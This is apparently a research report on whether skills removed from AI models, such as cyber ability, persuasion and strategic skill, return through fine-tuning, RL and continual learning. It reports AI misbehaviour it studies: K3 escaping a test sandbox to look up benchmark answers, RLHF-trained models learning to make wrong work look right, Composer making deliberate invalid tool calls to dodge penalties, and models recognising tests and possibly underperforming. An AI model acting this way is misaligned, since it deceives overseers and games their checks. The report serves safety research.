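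IT之家 lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7% on ExploitBench. Different testers produced the two figures, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. But a large rise on a second test makes it less likely that the gain on Moonshot's internal test came from a peculiarity of that test.

General coding practice could explain much of the gain, as Anthropic believes it does for Opus 5. K3.1 Pro improved much less on Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, from 55.95% to 61.2%, but point gains on different tests aren't equivalent. As in the Opus 5 example, moderate improvements at each stage of an attack could produce many more complete exploits. IT之家 also reports that the model's shell commands have become clearly more reliable in real users' sessions, which would help at nearly every stage.

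RL on ordinary code may also have brought out security knowledge that K3 already had from pretraining. In that case, the filtering came too late to remove the knowledge and only withheld some of the practice in using it.

Another possibility is that the filter missed a lot. Many ordinary bugs are also security flaws, so a task about repairing a crash may teach a model how to cause one. Maier points out that Moonshot's announcement contains no information about its training data, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the removal was. If the remaining skill comes from missed material, a stricter filter would reduce it, but if it comes from general coding, the filter would have to remove coding practice that a research assistant needs.

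Moonshot's other results do not show how much, if at all, filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's coding ability. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench it scored 74.7%, well behind their 91.0% and 100%. Filtering could produce this pattern, but K3.1 Pro was also far behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, with 38.1% against 63.3% and 68.1%, so it may simply be weaker on several kinds of hard technical work. Maier adds that the rivals' scores come from a mixture of leaderboards, other companies' documents and Moonshot's own runs. Coding scores for the unfiltered version would allow a direct comparison, but Moonshot has published a comparison of the two versions only on the cyber test.

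### Tencent and Alibaba

Moonshot filtered out cyber material to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express quotes the company, not to make the model bad at hacking. That aim was modest. In Moonshot's internal test, K3.1 Pro scored just below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with filtering and would have scored above it without. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that nobody else is checking.

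A news report by Ding and Anderson covers two other Chinese developers. In November 2026, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. The report also describes Alibaba's recent models as having weaker offensive abilities. It gives no method or test scores for either company, so their reductions cannot be compared with Moonshot's.

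Withholding the weights stops outsiders from fine-tuning the full model, but it doesn't limit what the model might learn from Alibaba's own later training. That is the risk for a developer that keeps improving a research assistant.

These companies also had a political reason to advertise weaker hacking skills. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Measurements by outsiders would therefore be especially useful. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no method could eliminate the risk.

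### Fine-tuning the released weights

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They became available on 4 November under a licence that allows users to modify and fine-tune the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore test whether further training restores the missing skill. Neither such an experiment nor any outside test of the model's cyber skill seems to have made the news.

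Hardware is a serious obstacle. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in their usual format and 1.4 terabytes in a heavily compressed one, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Most of the laboratory experiments on relearning used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

Moonshot's internal test would also be a poor way to measure recovery. The recovery fraction would be

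(score after further training − 81.0) / (90.5 − 81.0)

On a test with 21 tasks, solving one more would raise this fraction by 0.5, and solving two more would count as complete recovery. A larger test would be better, but an experimenter would also need the unfiltered version of the model to know what score to expect on it.

Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on exploits would probably raise its score quickly, because it already solves most of the tasks. Training it on research tasks that contain no security work would be more informative for a research assistant. If its cyber skill then rose, that would show that research practice alone can strengthen that skill.

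### Checking tasks as well as text

A developer who trains a research assistant by RL will probably need thousands of tasks, and may take many of them from public code, published papers and existing tests. Some of these tasks could teach cyber skills without being labelled as cyber tasks. For example, a task about reproducing a paper on software testing might reward inputs that crash a program, and the tests for a bug fix might include a working exploit. A filter that searches for words such as "hacking" would miss both, so someone has to check what a model must do to earn a high score.

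Even a careful check of the tasks would miss cyber skills that a model uses to cheat. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a closed computing environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. This happened during testing, but training that rewarded those answers would have reinforced the escape. Developers therefore also need to examine the rollouts, especially the successful ones, for methods the task did not require.

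Moonshot reportedly noticed the problem because the model's cyber skill kept rising during post-training. Other developers could check for the same rise by testing saved versions of a model at regular intervals, even when they believe their training tasks contain no security work.

Moonshot removed the security text and the security tasks at once, so its experiment doesn't show which contributed more. Answering this would require comparing four versions of the same model, trained with both, only the text, only the tasks, and neither. If most of the difference came from the tasks, a developer could get much of the effect by removing them from the RL environments, without repeating mid-training.

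## Persuasion and strategic skill

No published study seems to have removed persuasion or strategic skill from a model and then trained it on research. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments that measure how ordinary models gain these skills and from comparisons of finished models.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with language models about politics. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model tried to move them towards a chosen position. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

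Persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Post-training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were apparently the same size but differed by 3.50 points in persuasion. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between them, but if the new training had some other purpose, persuasion rose as a side effect, as Anthropic believes cyber skill did in Opus 5.

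The researchers also tried to increase persuasion directly. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.32 points on average. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

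Choosing among the persuading model's replies doesn't change its weights, so the better replies are ones it already writes some of the time. RL could make them more common if the reward favoured them. If a removal lowered a model's average persuasiveness but left a few good replies in every dozen, training with such a reward might soon undo it.

The most persuasive replies contained a lot of information. The researchers compared eight instructions, and telling a model to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Some psychological techniques, such as framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

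More persuasive models were usually less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower in the newer GPT-4o than in the older one, and choosing the most persuasive replies lowered it by 2.22 points in the Llama models. But false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A research assistant that regained its persuasive skill in this way might also become worse at research, which could give its developer an early warning.

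### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used 18,978 conversations to compare newer models with skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points further the AI moved people's opinions than each group did.

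| Human persuaders | AI's advantage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

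The AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers from a fundraising firm did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later.

These results make persuasion an awkward skill to remove from a research assistant. Fabien Roger's list of information to remove includes known persuasion strategies, but an AI that forgot named techniques would probably keep most of its advantage. That advantage seems to come from recalling many relevant facts and arranging them into an argument, which a research assistant also has to do. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a debater that works largely by retrieving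 and combining evidence from a large collection. Expert debate coaches preferred its arguments and evidence.

A developer could instead limit how fast and how much an assistant writes to people. Further training cannot undo this limit because it is outside the weights. However, such a limit doesn't suit research papers. The experiments also tested only text conversations between strangers, mostly about policy, so they provide little evidence of how well an assistant could persuade its own supervisors that a result is sound.

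### When a reviewer supplies the reward

Research training could also reward persuasion directly. No program can check whether a research plan is wise or a paper's conclusion is justified, so developers may have people or language models score the work. The score depends on whether the work convinces the judge. If the judge can't tell a sound argument from a merely convincing one, RL will reinforce both.

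Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually rewards a model based on a second model's prediction of how people would rate its answers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with two rewards, one based on general preferences between chatbot replies and one based on human judgements of similar arguments.

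The other model wrote programs. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with only a few simple tests, so the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. New evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
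| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | up 18.3 points |

The models were hardly more correct after training, so most of the extra approval came from making wrong work look right. Nobody had told them to mislead anyone, but they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

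This experiment is the closest to the reviewer route because it combines RL, an imperfect judge and a separate measure of correctness. However, the models were small, and a reviewer with more time would probably catch more errors. The experiment also does not show whether learning to defend wrong answers makes a model better at changing political opinions or winning donations.

Removing persuasion skills beforehand might not stop the model from learning them this way, because RL can reinforce attempts that are only slightly more convincing than others. Filtering the training data would have the same weakness, since the model would learn from the judge's scores what the filter had removed.

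An AI judge may be even easier to mislead than a person with enough time. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote AI research papers without running any experiments. Its techniques included exaggerated gains, selective comparisons, impressive but invented statistics and proofs with a hidden gap. Three other OpenAI models reviewed the papers, with acceptance thresholds based on 200 real conference submissions. In the most successful setting, the reviewers accepted 82.0% of the fabricated papers. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough to accept. Asking them to look for fabrication helped little, and they detected it barely better than chance.

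GPT-5 received no feedback from the reviewers in this experiment. A developer could add RL that rewards acceptance. At an 82% acceptance rate, about 96% of groups of 16 papers would contain both acceptances and rejections, so nearly every group would help the model learn to convince the reviewers. The developer could require real experiments, but the assistant could still choose comparisons that make its results look good.

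Training the judge further may not solve the problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) followed OLMo 3, an open model, through four stages of post-training and measured how well it evaluated sources, with zero meaning no discrimination. Its score for distinguishing coherent methods from incoherent ones rose from 0.44 to 0.61, but its score for spotting fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. An assistant rewarded by such a judge would have a reason to describe its methods carefully but little reason to report accurate numbers.

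Other evidence suggests that rhetoric has limits as a way to earn reward. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote papers while keeping their scientific content the same. The rewrites tended to raise low scores and lower high ones. Further rounds of rewriting helped less and less, and a second rewrite that used a reviewer's advice was not consistently better than one that didn't. However, making the reviewer stricter lowered scores by 1.36 points on average without consistently making it less sensitive to rhetoric. RL could try far more variations than a few rounds of rewriting, so it might find wording that these rewrites missed.

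Nobody seems to have trained a research model on reviewers' scores and then measured how persuasive it had become. Automated judges for such training already exist. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026), for example, trains models to score scientific text against written criteria. Goel and colleagues' grader only read the plans, so the experts' preference for the trained model's plans could mean that those plans were better, more convincing or both, and only carrying them out could show which.

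A developer could avoid some of the problem by rewarding only results that a program can reproduce. But the assistant might then again earn rewards by exploiting flaws in the program, so reducing the incentive for persuasion could increase the incentive for cyber skill.

### The influence-campaign test

Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 5 includes a test in which a model runs a political influence campaign for several simulated weeks. The model has to obtain accounts, write posts, read replies and track its results across several social media platforms, which ban accounts and limit how often they can post. In one scenario the aim is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it is to inflame divisions between social groups. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty, using versions of the models that had been trained less to refuse harmful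 requests. The table gives median scores out of 32.

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was still far from able to run such an operation alone and would need substantial human direction. It scored only 2 to 2.5 points higher than Opus 4.8, while the number of full exploits in the Firefox test rose from 22 to 131. This suggests that persuasion improved much more slowly than cyber skill between the two models.

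The contrast is smaller when the tests give partial credit in similar ways. Opus 5 closed about a quarter of the gap between Opus 4.8's campaign scores and the maximum, and about 44% of the corresponding gap on ExploitBench's 16 steps. Points on different tests are not equivalent, and some of the two-point difference may be due to chance because each scenario had only eight runs. Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 5 in one scenario and lower in the other.

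The campaign test is also only a partial measure of persuasion. Much of the work is managing accounts and recovering from bans, and no real voters read the posts. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had already raised much more money than professional canvassers. A model can therefore be very persuasive in conversation and still be unable to run a campaign.

The skills may well grow at different rates, because cyber skill can rise with ordinary coding practice, while feedback about persuasion is slower and less exact. Hackenburg and colleagues also noted in 2025 that people may have psychological limits on how much a conversation can change their views. Such limits would slow further gains in persuasion.

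The type of research training could reverse this order. An assistant trained on code graded by programs would probably regain cyber skill faster than persuasion, but one trained on written arguments graded by reviewers might regain persuasion faster. No experiment has removed both skills from the same model and compared how quickly they return under the two kinds of reward.

### Awareness of being tested

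When a model recognizes a test, it has inferred something about its developer's purposes, which is part of strategic skill. It could then behave well only when it thinks someone is checking.

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied how often models mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes 2025 work in which such mentions became more frequent during RL. They rose considerably even after RL that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no training against scheming (secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's). Such capability training is much closer to research training than to any attempt to teach strategy.

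Results for OLMo 3 are more detailed because researchers could test it at different stages of training. The model hardly ever mentioned tests during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning made such mentions much more common, DPO reduced them, and RL on tasks with checkable answers increased them again. In another comparison, extending only the RL stage roughly doubled them.

These figures are based on what a model writes in its reasoning, which is an imperfect measure of what it has recognized. DPO might have taught OLMo 3 to stop mentioning tests without making it worse at spotting them. RL might have increased the mentions by making the model write out more of its reasoning. Recognizing a test also requires much less skill than planning around an opponent over many steps.

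The rate also depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models that exploit loopholes in their instructions very rarely mentioned being tested. According to the paper, they probably sometimes noticed without saying so.

Anthropic's reports do not show a steady rise in its models' awareness of being tested. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but further analysis found that it could often distinguish a test from real use without saying so. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on a later report, says that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos, although one automated audit suggested the opposite. Awareness was also elevated in Opus 5, but less than in some other recent models.

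The evidence is mixed on whether this awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes one study in which mentioning a test had little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of the models' safety training may have come from recognizing the tests.

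If a research assistant regained a removed skill and recognized a test for it, it might deliberately do badly, making the skill's return harder to detect. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance in Opus 5. Anthropic tries to make its behavioural tests harder to recognize by using real working environments and its own code, and a developer testing for regrowth could do the same.

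An assistant that works on AI safety may be trained on papers about how researchers test models. In one experiment in the same paper, fine-tuning on invented documents about test design made models score as safer, even though the models didn't mention the tests. Further training on safety research might have a similar effect, which counting how often a model mentions the tests would not reveal.

### From games to reasoning

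Competitive games offer a more direct way to study strategic skill, since players have to anticipate their opponents. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by RL on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did.

One player may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first. Without a correction, training would reward a model partly for having the better position. The researchers therefore subtracted the usual result for that role:

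A = R − b

Here R is the player's result, b is a running average of results for the same role in the same game, and A determines how strongly training reinforces the player's moves. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps.

After 400 steps of training only on games, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, while fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. The researchers found examples of habits that carried over from the games to mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

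Some of the gain may have come from general practice in writing out reasoning and giving usable answers. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained to follow instructions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had, gained only 2 points. But the training also helped a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model, so such practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

*Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play may teach tricks that work in only one game, such as knowing that a king beats a queen. Its modified method gives more weight to reasoning that should transfer. This improved results in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

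For a research assistant, whether training on reasoning makes a model better at games matters more than the reverse. No controlled experiment seems to have tested this. A developer would need to test the same model in games before and after training it on mathematics or research, but the available studies compare different models or analyse how finished models play.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. Larger models played better, and none needed special training to complete games. The paper describes well-timed betrayals and long-term planning that nobody had explicitly taught. Strategic skill can therefore come from general training, but larger models differ from smaller ones in much more than their ability to reason.

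*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning in a game where cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. The reasoning models cooperated in every round. The models without reasoning often didn't, and they reacted to the other player's reputation and emotions, which were irrelevant to the best choice. Even at minimal reasoning effort, the reasoning models still cooperated, with one exception. The difference may therefore come more from training than from how long the models think. However, this game has an obvious best move, and finding it takes much less skill than outwitting an opponent.

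*GENSTRAT* (2026) examined which kinds of reasoning are associated with success in a wider range of games. Models won by larger margins when their reasoning matched a game's demands for planning ahead or dealing with hidden information, but there was no such link for reasoning about the opponent. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that strategic skill may not return all at once. Research gives an assistant constant practice in planning ahead and working with incomplete information, so those skills might return first. Predicting a rival's next move might take longer, unless the training also included negotiation, debate or competition with other agents.

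## Continual learning and adaptation on the job

An assistant can keep changing after its release. In continual learning, the developer repeatedly updates the model's weights while people use it. The assistant may also write notes that it reads in later sessions, or learn what it needs during a single task by searching the literature or following a user's instructions. Only continual learning changes the weights, but all three can restore a removed skill to the system as a whole.

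An AI research assistant can learn on the job from what it reads, from saved notes, and from changes to its weights, and these last for different lengths of time. What the assistant reads during a task is gone when the task ends, unless someone saves it, and a note lasts until someone deletes it. A change to the weights affects every later session, and nobody can delete it like a file.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, make a similar division for private information, which an agent may hold in its weights, keep in its memory or find with tools such as web search. They score how much of the removed information an agent reveals, and judge the removal by the worst case:

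recoverability = highest average score over all routes and ways of asking

One way to regain the skill is enough for the removal to fail. In one example, unlearning made the model invent an answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A research assistant that did this might not think to look up the missing fact, but its research would also be less reliable.

An agent can retrieve a removed fact from its notes, use it and write it into new notes, and later training on those sessions can put the fact back into the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "backflow" in *Agentic Unlearning*. A skill could return the same way. If an assistant rediscovered a removed method of attack and saved it, later versions could learn the method without having to rediscover it.

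### A model retrained on its users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains its models on live use. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the process for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version and collect data for the next one. In a simplified version of the reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

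0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

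Nobody had removed a skill from Composer, so Cursor's results don't show whether a removed skill would return. Cursor's regression tests would also be poorly suited to detecting a returning cyber skill, because they check for abilities that have got worse. A developer would have to add tests that block a release when the model does too well on cyber tasks.

The rewards could also favour persuasion, because a model that convinced users its faulty code was fine would receive fewer dissatisfied replies. Getting users to keep that code in their projects would be harder.

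Composer learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor found the editing problem through monitoring and corrected the reward in both cases. Neither trick takes much strategic skill, but live training strengthened both without anyone intending it.

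### How small gains could add up

Frequent updates could restore a lot of a skill even if each one restores very little. Suppose that every update restores 2% of what is still missing. The recovery fraction after n updates is then

recovery fraction = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

and reaches one half after about 35 updates. The time this takes depends on how often the developer updates the model.

| Time between updates | Half restored (35 updates) | 90% restored (114 updates) |
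|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, as for Tab | 3 days | 10 days |
| 5 hours, as for Composer | 7 days | 24 days |
| 1 month | 3 years | 9.5 years |

The 2% rate is an assumption, and no experiment has measured it for a model in use. At 0.2% per update, half the skill would return after 347 updates. The skill might also return suddenly after a rare success in RL, or not return at all.

Gradual recovery would be hard to notice from one update to the next. Zephyr-7B lost 15.8 points on WMDP's cyber questions, so restoring 2% of that would raise its score by 0.3 points, which is less than the test's margin of error of about 1 point. After ten updates the total rise would be 2.9 points, which the test could probably detect. A developer should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the model just after the removal.

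### Teaching a removed subject through dialogue

Instruction can become permanent if a developer trains the model on it. Song, Guo and Lin (2026) wanted an artificial student for human learners to teach. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, they used unlearning to make Mistral-7B worse at Python, then had another model teach it again.

In one study, researchers tested unlearning with 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 programming concepts. The forget set, the questions the model was meant to unlearn, contained between 10% and 50% of the questions on the 16 most common concepts. For each question in this set, the researchers trained the model towards three plausible wrong answers. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75% at the lowest level of unlearning, and to below 50% once the forget set included 40% of the questions.

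In the teaching stage, the unlearned model answered a question and explained its choice, and a judge model assessed both. If the answer was not good enough, DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as a coach, explained the mistake. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the dialogue before it tried the question again. Because the weights changed between attempts, the study doesn't show what the conversation alone would have achieved.

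In one example, the model first claimed that a Python command for linking two errors was a security feature that hid the original error. After the coaching, it chose the right option and explained that the command keeps the original error visible for debugging.

The teaching restored part of the lost accuracy at every level of unlearning, but never all of it. Song and colleagues plot the recovered scores on a graph but don't give exact figures. Coaching generally worked better than retraining the model on the removed questions and answers, especially when 10–30% of the questions had been removed. With 30% or 50% removed, the model's answers during coaching stayed poor for a long time, with only occasional successes.

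The researchers attribute the incomplete recovery to gaps in the model's understanding of the concepts. The unlearning method may also have contributed, because it had trained the model towards wrong answers. The coaching therefore had to correct those errors as well as supply what was missing. The evaluation also used different questions from the coaching, so learning the coached answers would not have been enough.

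Without a control model that had never learned Python, nobody can tell how much of the skill the coaching restored and how much it taught from scratch. Either way, an assistant could regain a removed skill if a user explains it in a conversation and the developer trains the assistant on that conversation.

Cursor's method is less direct, because RL reinforces the model's responses and not the user's explanations. But an explanation might lead to a better response, and if the user accepts that response, training makes similar ones more likely in later sessions, even without an explanation.

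### Freezing the weights and limiting what the assistant reads

Removed skills cannot return through training if the assistant's weights are frozen. However, the assistant then stops improving from experience, and a competing model that is updated several times a day may soon overtake it. Freezing the weights also does not prevent the other two forms of adaptation. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biology when the prompt contained the relevant text, and Zhao and colleagues' models rebuilt some algorithms during a task.

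A developer could also restrict what the assistant reads and keeps. *Agentic Unlearning* proposes a method for deleting information from an agent's notes. The method blocks the original record, then traces the summaries and other notes made from it and deletes those that have no other source. It changes the weights last, so that the agent can't retrieve the information during the update and learn it again. On medical questions, the method reportedly improved privacy by 24.8% and kept accuracy above 90%.

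Patient records are much easier to trace than skills. A note about an exploit may have an obvious source, but an assistant could develop a way of persuading reviewers over hundreds of sessions without ever writing it down explicitly. Restricting the literature an assistant can read hinders research more, and doing so for persuasion and strategic skill would be as hard as filtering the training data.

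### Retesting after every update

A developer can let the assistant keep learning and retest the three removed skills, but the tests take time and money. An automated test of software exploits might fit into a five-hour cycle. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges are more demanding, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and a persuasion test may need thousands of human participants. A developer would have to decide what to test before measuring strategic skill.

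One compromise is to run the quick tests on every version and the others at longer intervals. The right interval depends on how fast the skill returns. If each five-hour update restored 2% of what was still missing, about 95% of the removed skill would return within a month, before a monthly test could detect it. A developer who can't test persuasion more than once a month should probably not update the model every five hours.

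A low score also doesn't show how close a skill is to returning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models towards a behaviour, such as giving safe answers or writing positive reviews, then trained them in the opposite direction until their scores were roughly back where they started. When they repeated the original training, models that had spent longer on it the first time learned the behaviour faster, even though all the models began the repeat with similar scores.

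These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning, but they suggest a better test. A developer could copy each new version, briefly train the copy on material from the removed field and measure how quickly the skill returns. If it returns in fewer training steps with each version, the suppression is probably weakening, even if the released model's score hasn't changed. This test requires an extra training run for every skill and version.

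### Repeating the removal

If a skill returns, the developer can remove it again, but repeated unlearning can damage the model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, reports that each step in a sequence often costs much more than 3% of a model's general performance. Even at 3% per step, 20 steps would leave only 54% of it:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested much longer sequences of up to 300 unlearning requests. Their method, FIT, skips redundant material, chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method for each request and changes only a quarter of the layers. They compared it with older methods and with ALKN, a method for repeated unlearning introduced in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026). The table shows scores in percent after 300 requests. The reference model had never learned the removed material.

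| Method | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66.0 | 58.8 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 50.8 | 72.1 | 57.9 |
| ALKN | 62.2 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

Gradient ascent ruined both models. FIT preserved nearly all of their general knowledge, but Qwen3-14B still lost about 10 points in mathematics, which would matter for a research assistant. FIT's forgetting also became less exact as requests accumulated. Its score on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300, where a score of 1 means that the model handles the removed material just like the reference model.

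Each of these requests removed different text that the researchers had taught the models beforehand. A developer dealing with regrowth would remove the same skill repeatedly, which might do more damage per step. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* finds that unlearning removes too much when it treats partly forgotten material as if it were intact. A skill that has only begun to return is still partly forgotten, so the second removal should probably be weaker than the first. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that a skill that had returned and stayed for a long time might come back faster after its next removal.

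Protecting the model's other abilities can weaken the forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that, over a sequence of four requests to unlearn news articles, a model trained with SimNPO lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was meant to retain. Adding a term that separates removed from retained material in the model's representations reduced that loss to 3.0%, but the forgetting score then fell from 0.839 to 0.604 over the sequence.

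Removals can also interfere with one another, so unlearning persuasion might partly restore a cyber skill that was removed earlier. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) tries to prevent this by limiting each update to changes that should leave earlier removals intact. On two benchmarks of factual knowledge, this method preserved more of the model's general ability without making it forget less of what was removed.

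A developer could avoid repeated unlearning by restoring the last version that passed the tests. The assistant would then lose everything it had learned since, and training it on the same data again might bring the skill back.

### Removals made to withstand later training

A removal that lasts longer would reduce the need for all these measures. One candidate is invariant unlearning (ILU), which Wang and colleagues designed to make a model less sensitive to later training. Its objective is

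L = L_unlearn + λ × ‖g‖²

Here g measures how much the loss on a sample dataset, such as school mathematics, would change if someone slightly rescaled the model's outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table shows Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on WMDP's biology questions across the six fine-tuning tasks. The last column averages its accuracy at three points during fine-tuning. The original model scored 64%.

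| Method | After unlearning | During later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% |

Adding ILU to RMU lowered the recovery fraction from about 0.81 to 0.09. Penalizing changes from three datasets instead of one did not help further. NPO with ILU showed no recovery on average, but it had removed much less to begin with.

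Wang and colleagues also compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the weights. After ordinary NPO, fine-tuning moved them partly in the opposite direction to unlearning. With ILU, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so learning the new task did little to reverse the removal.

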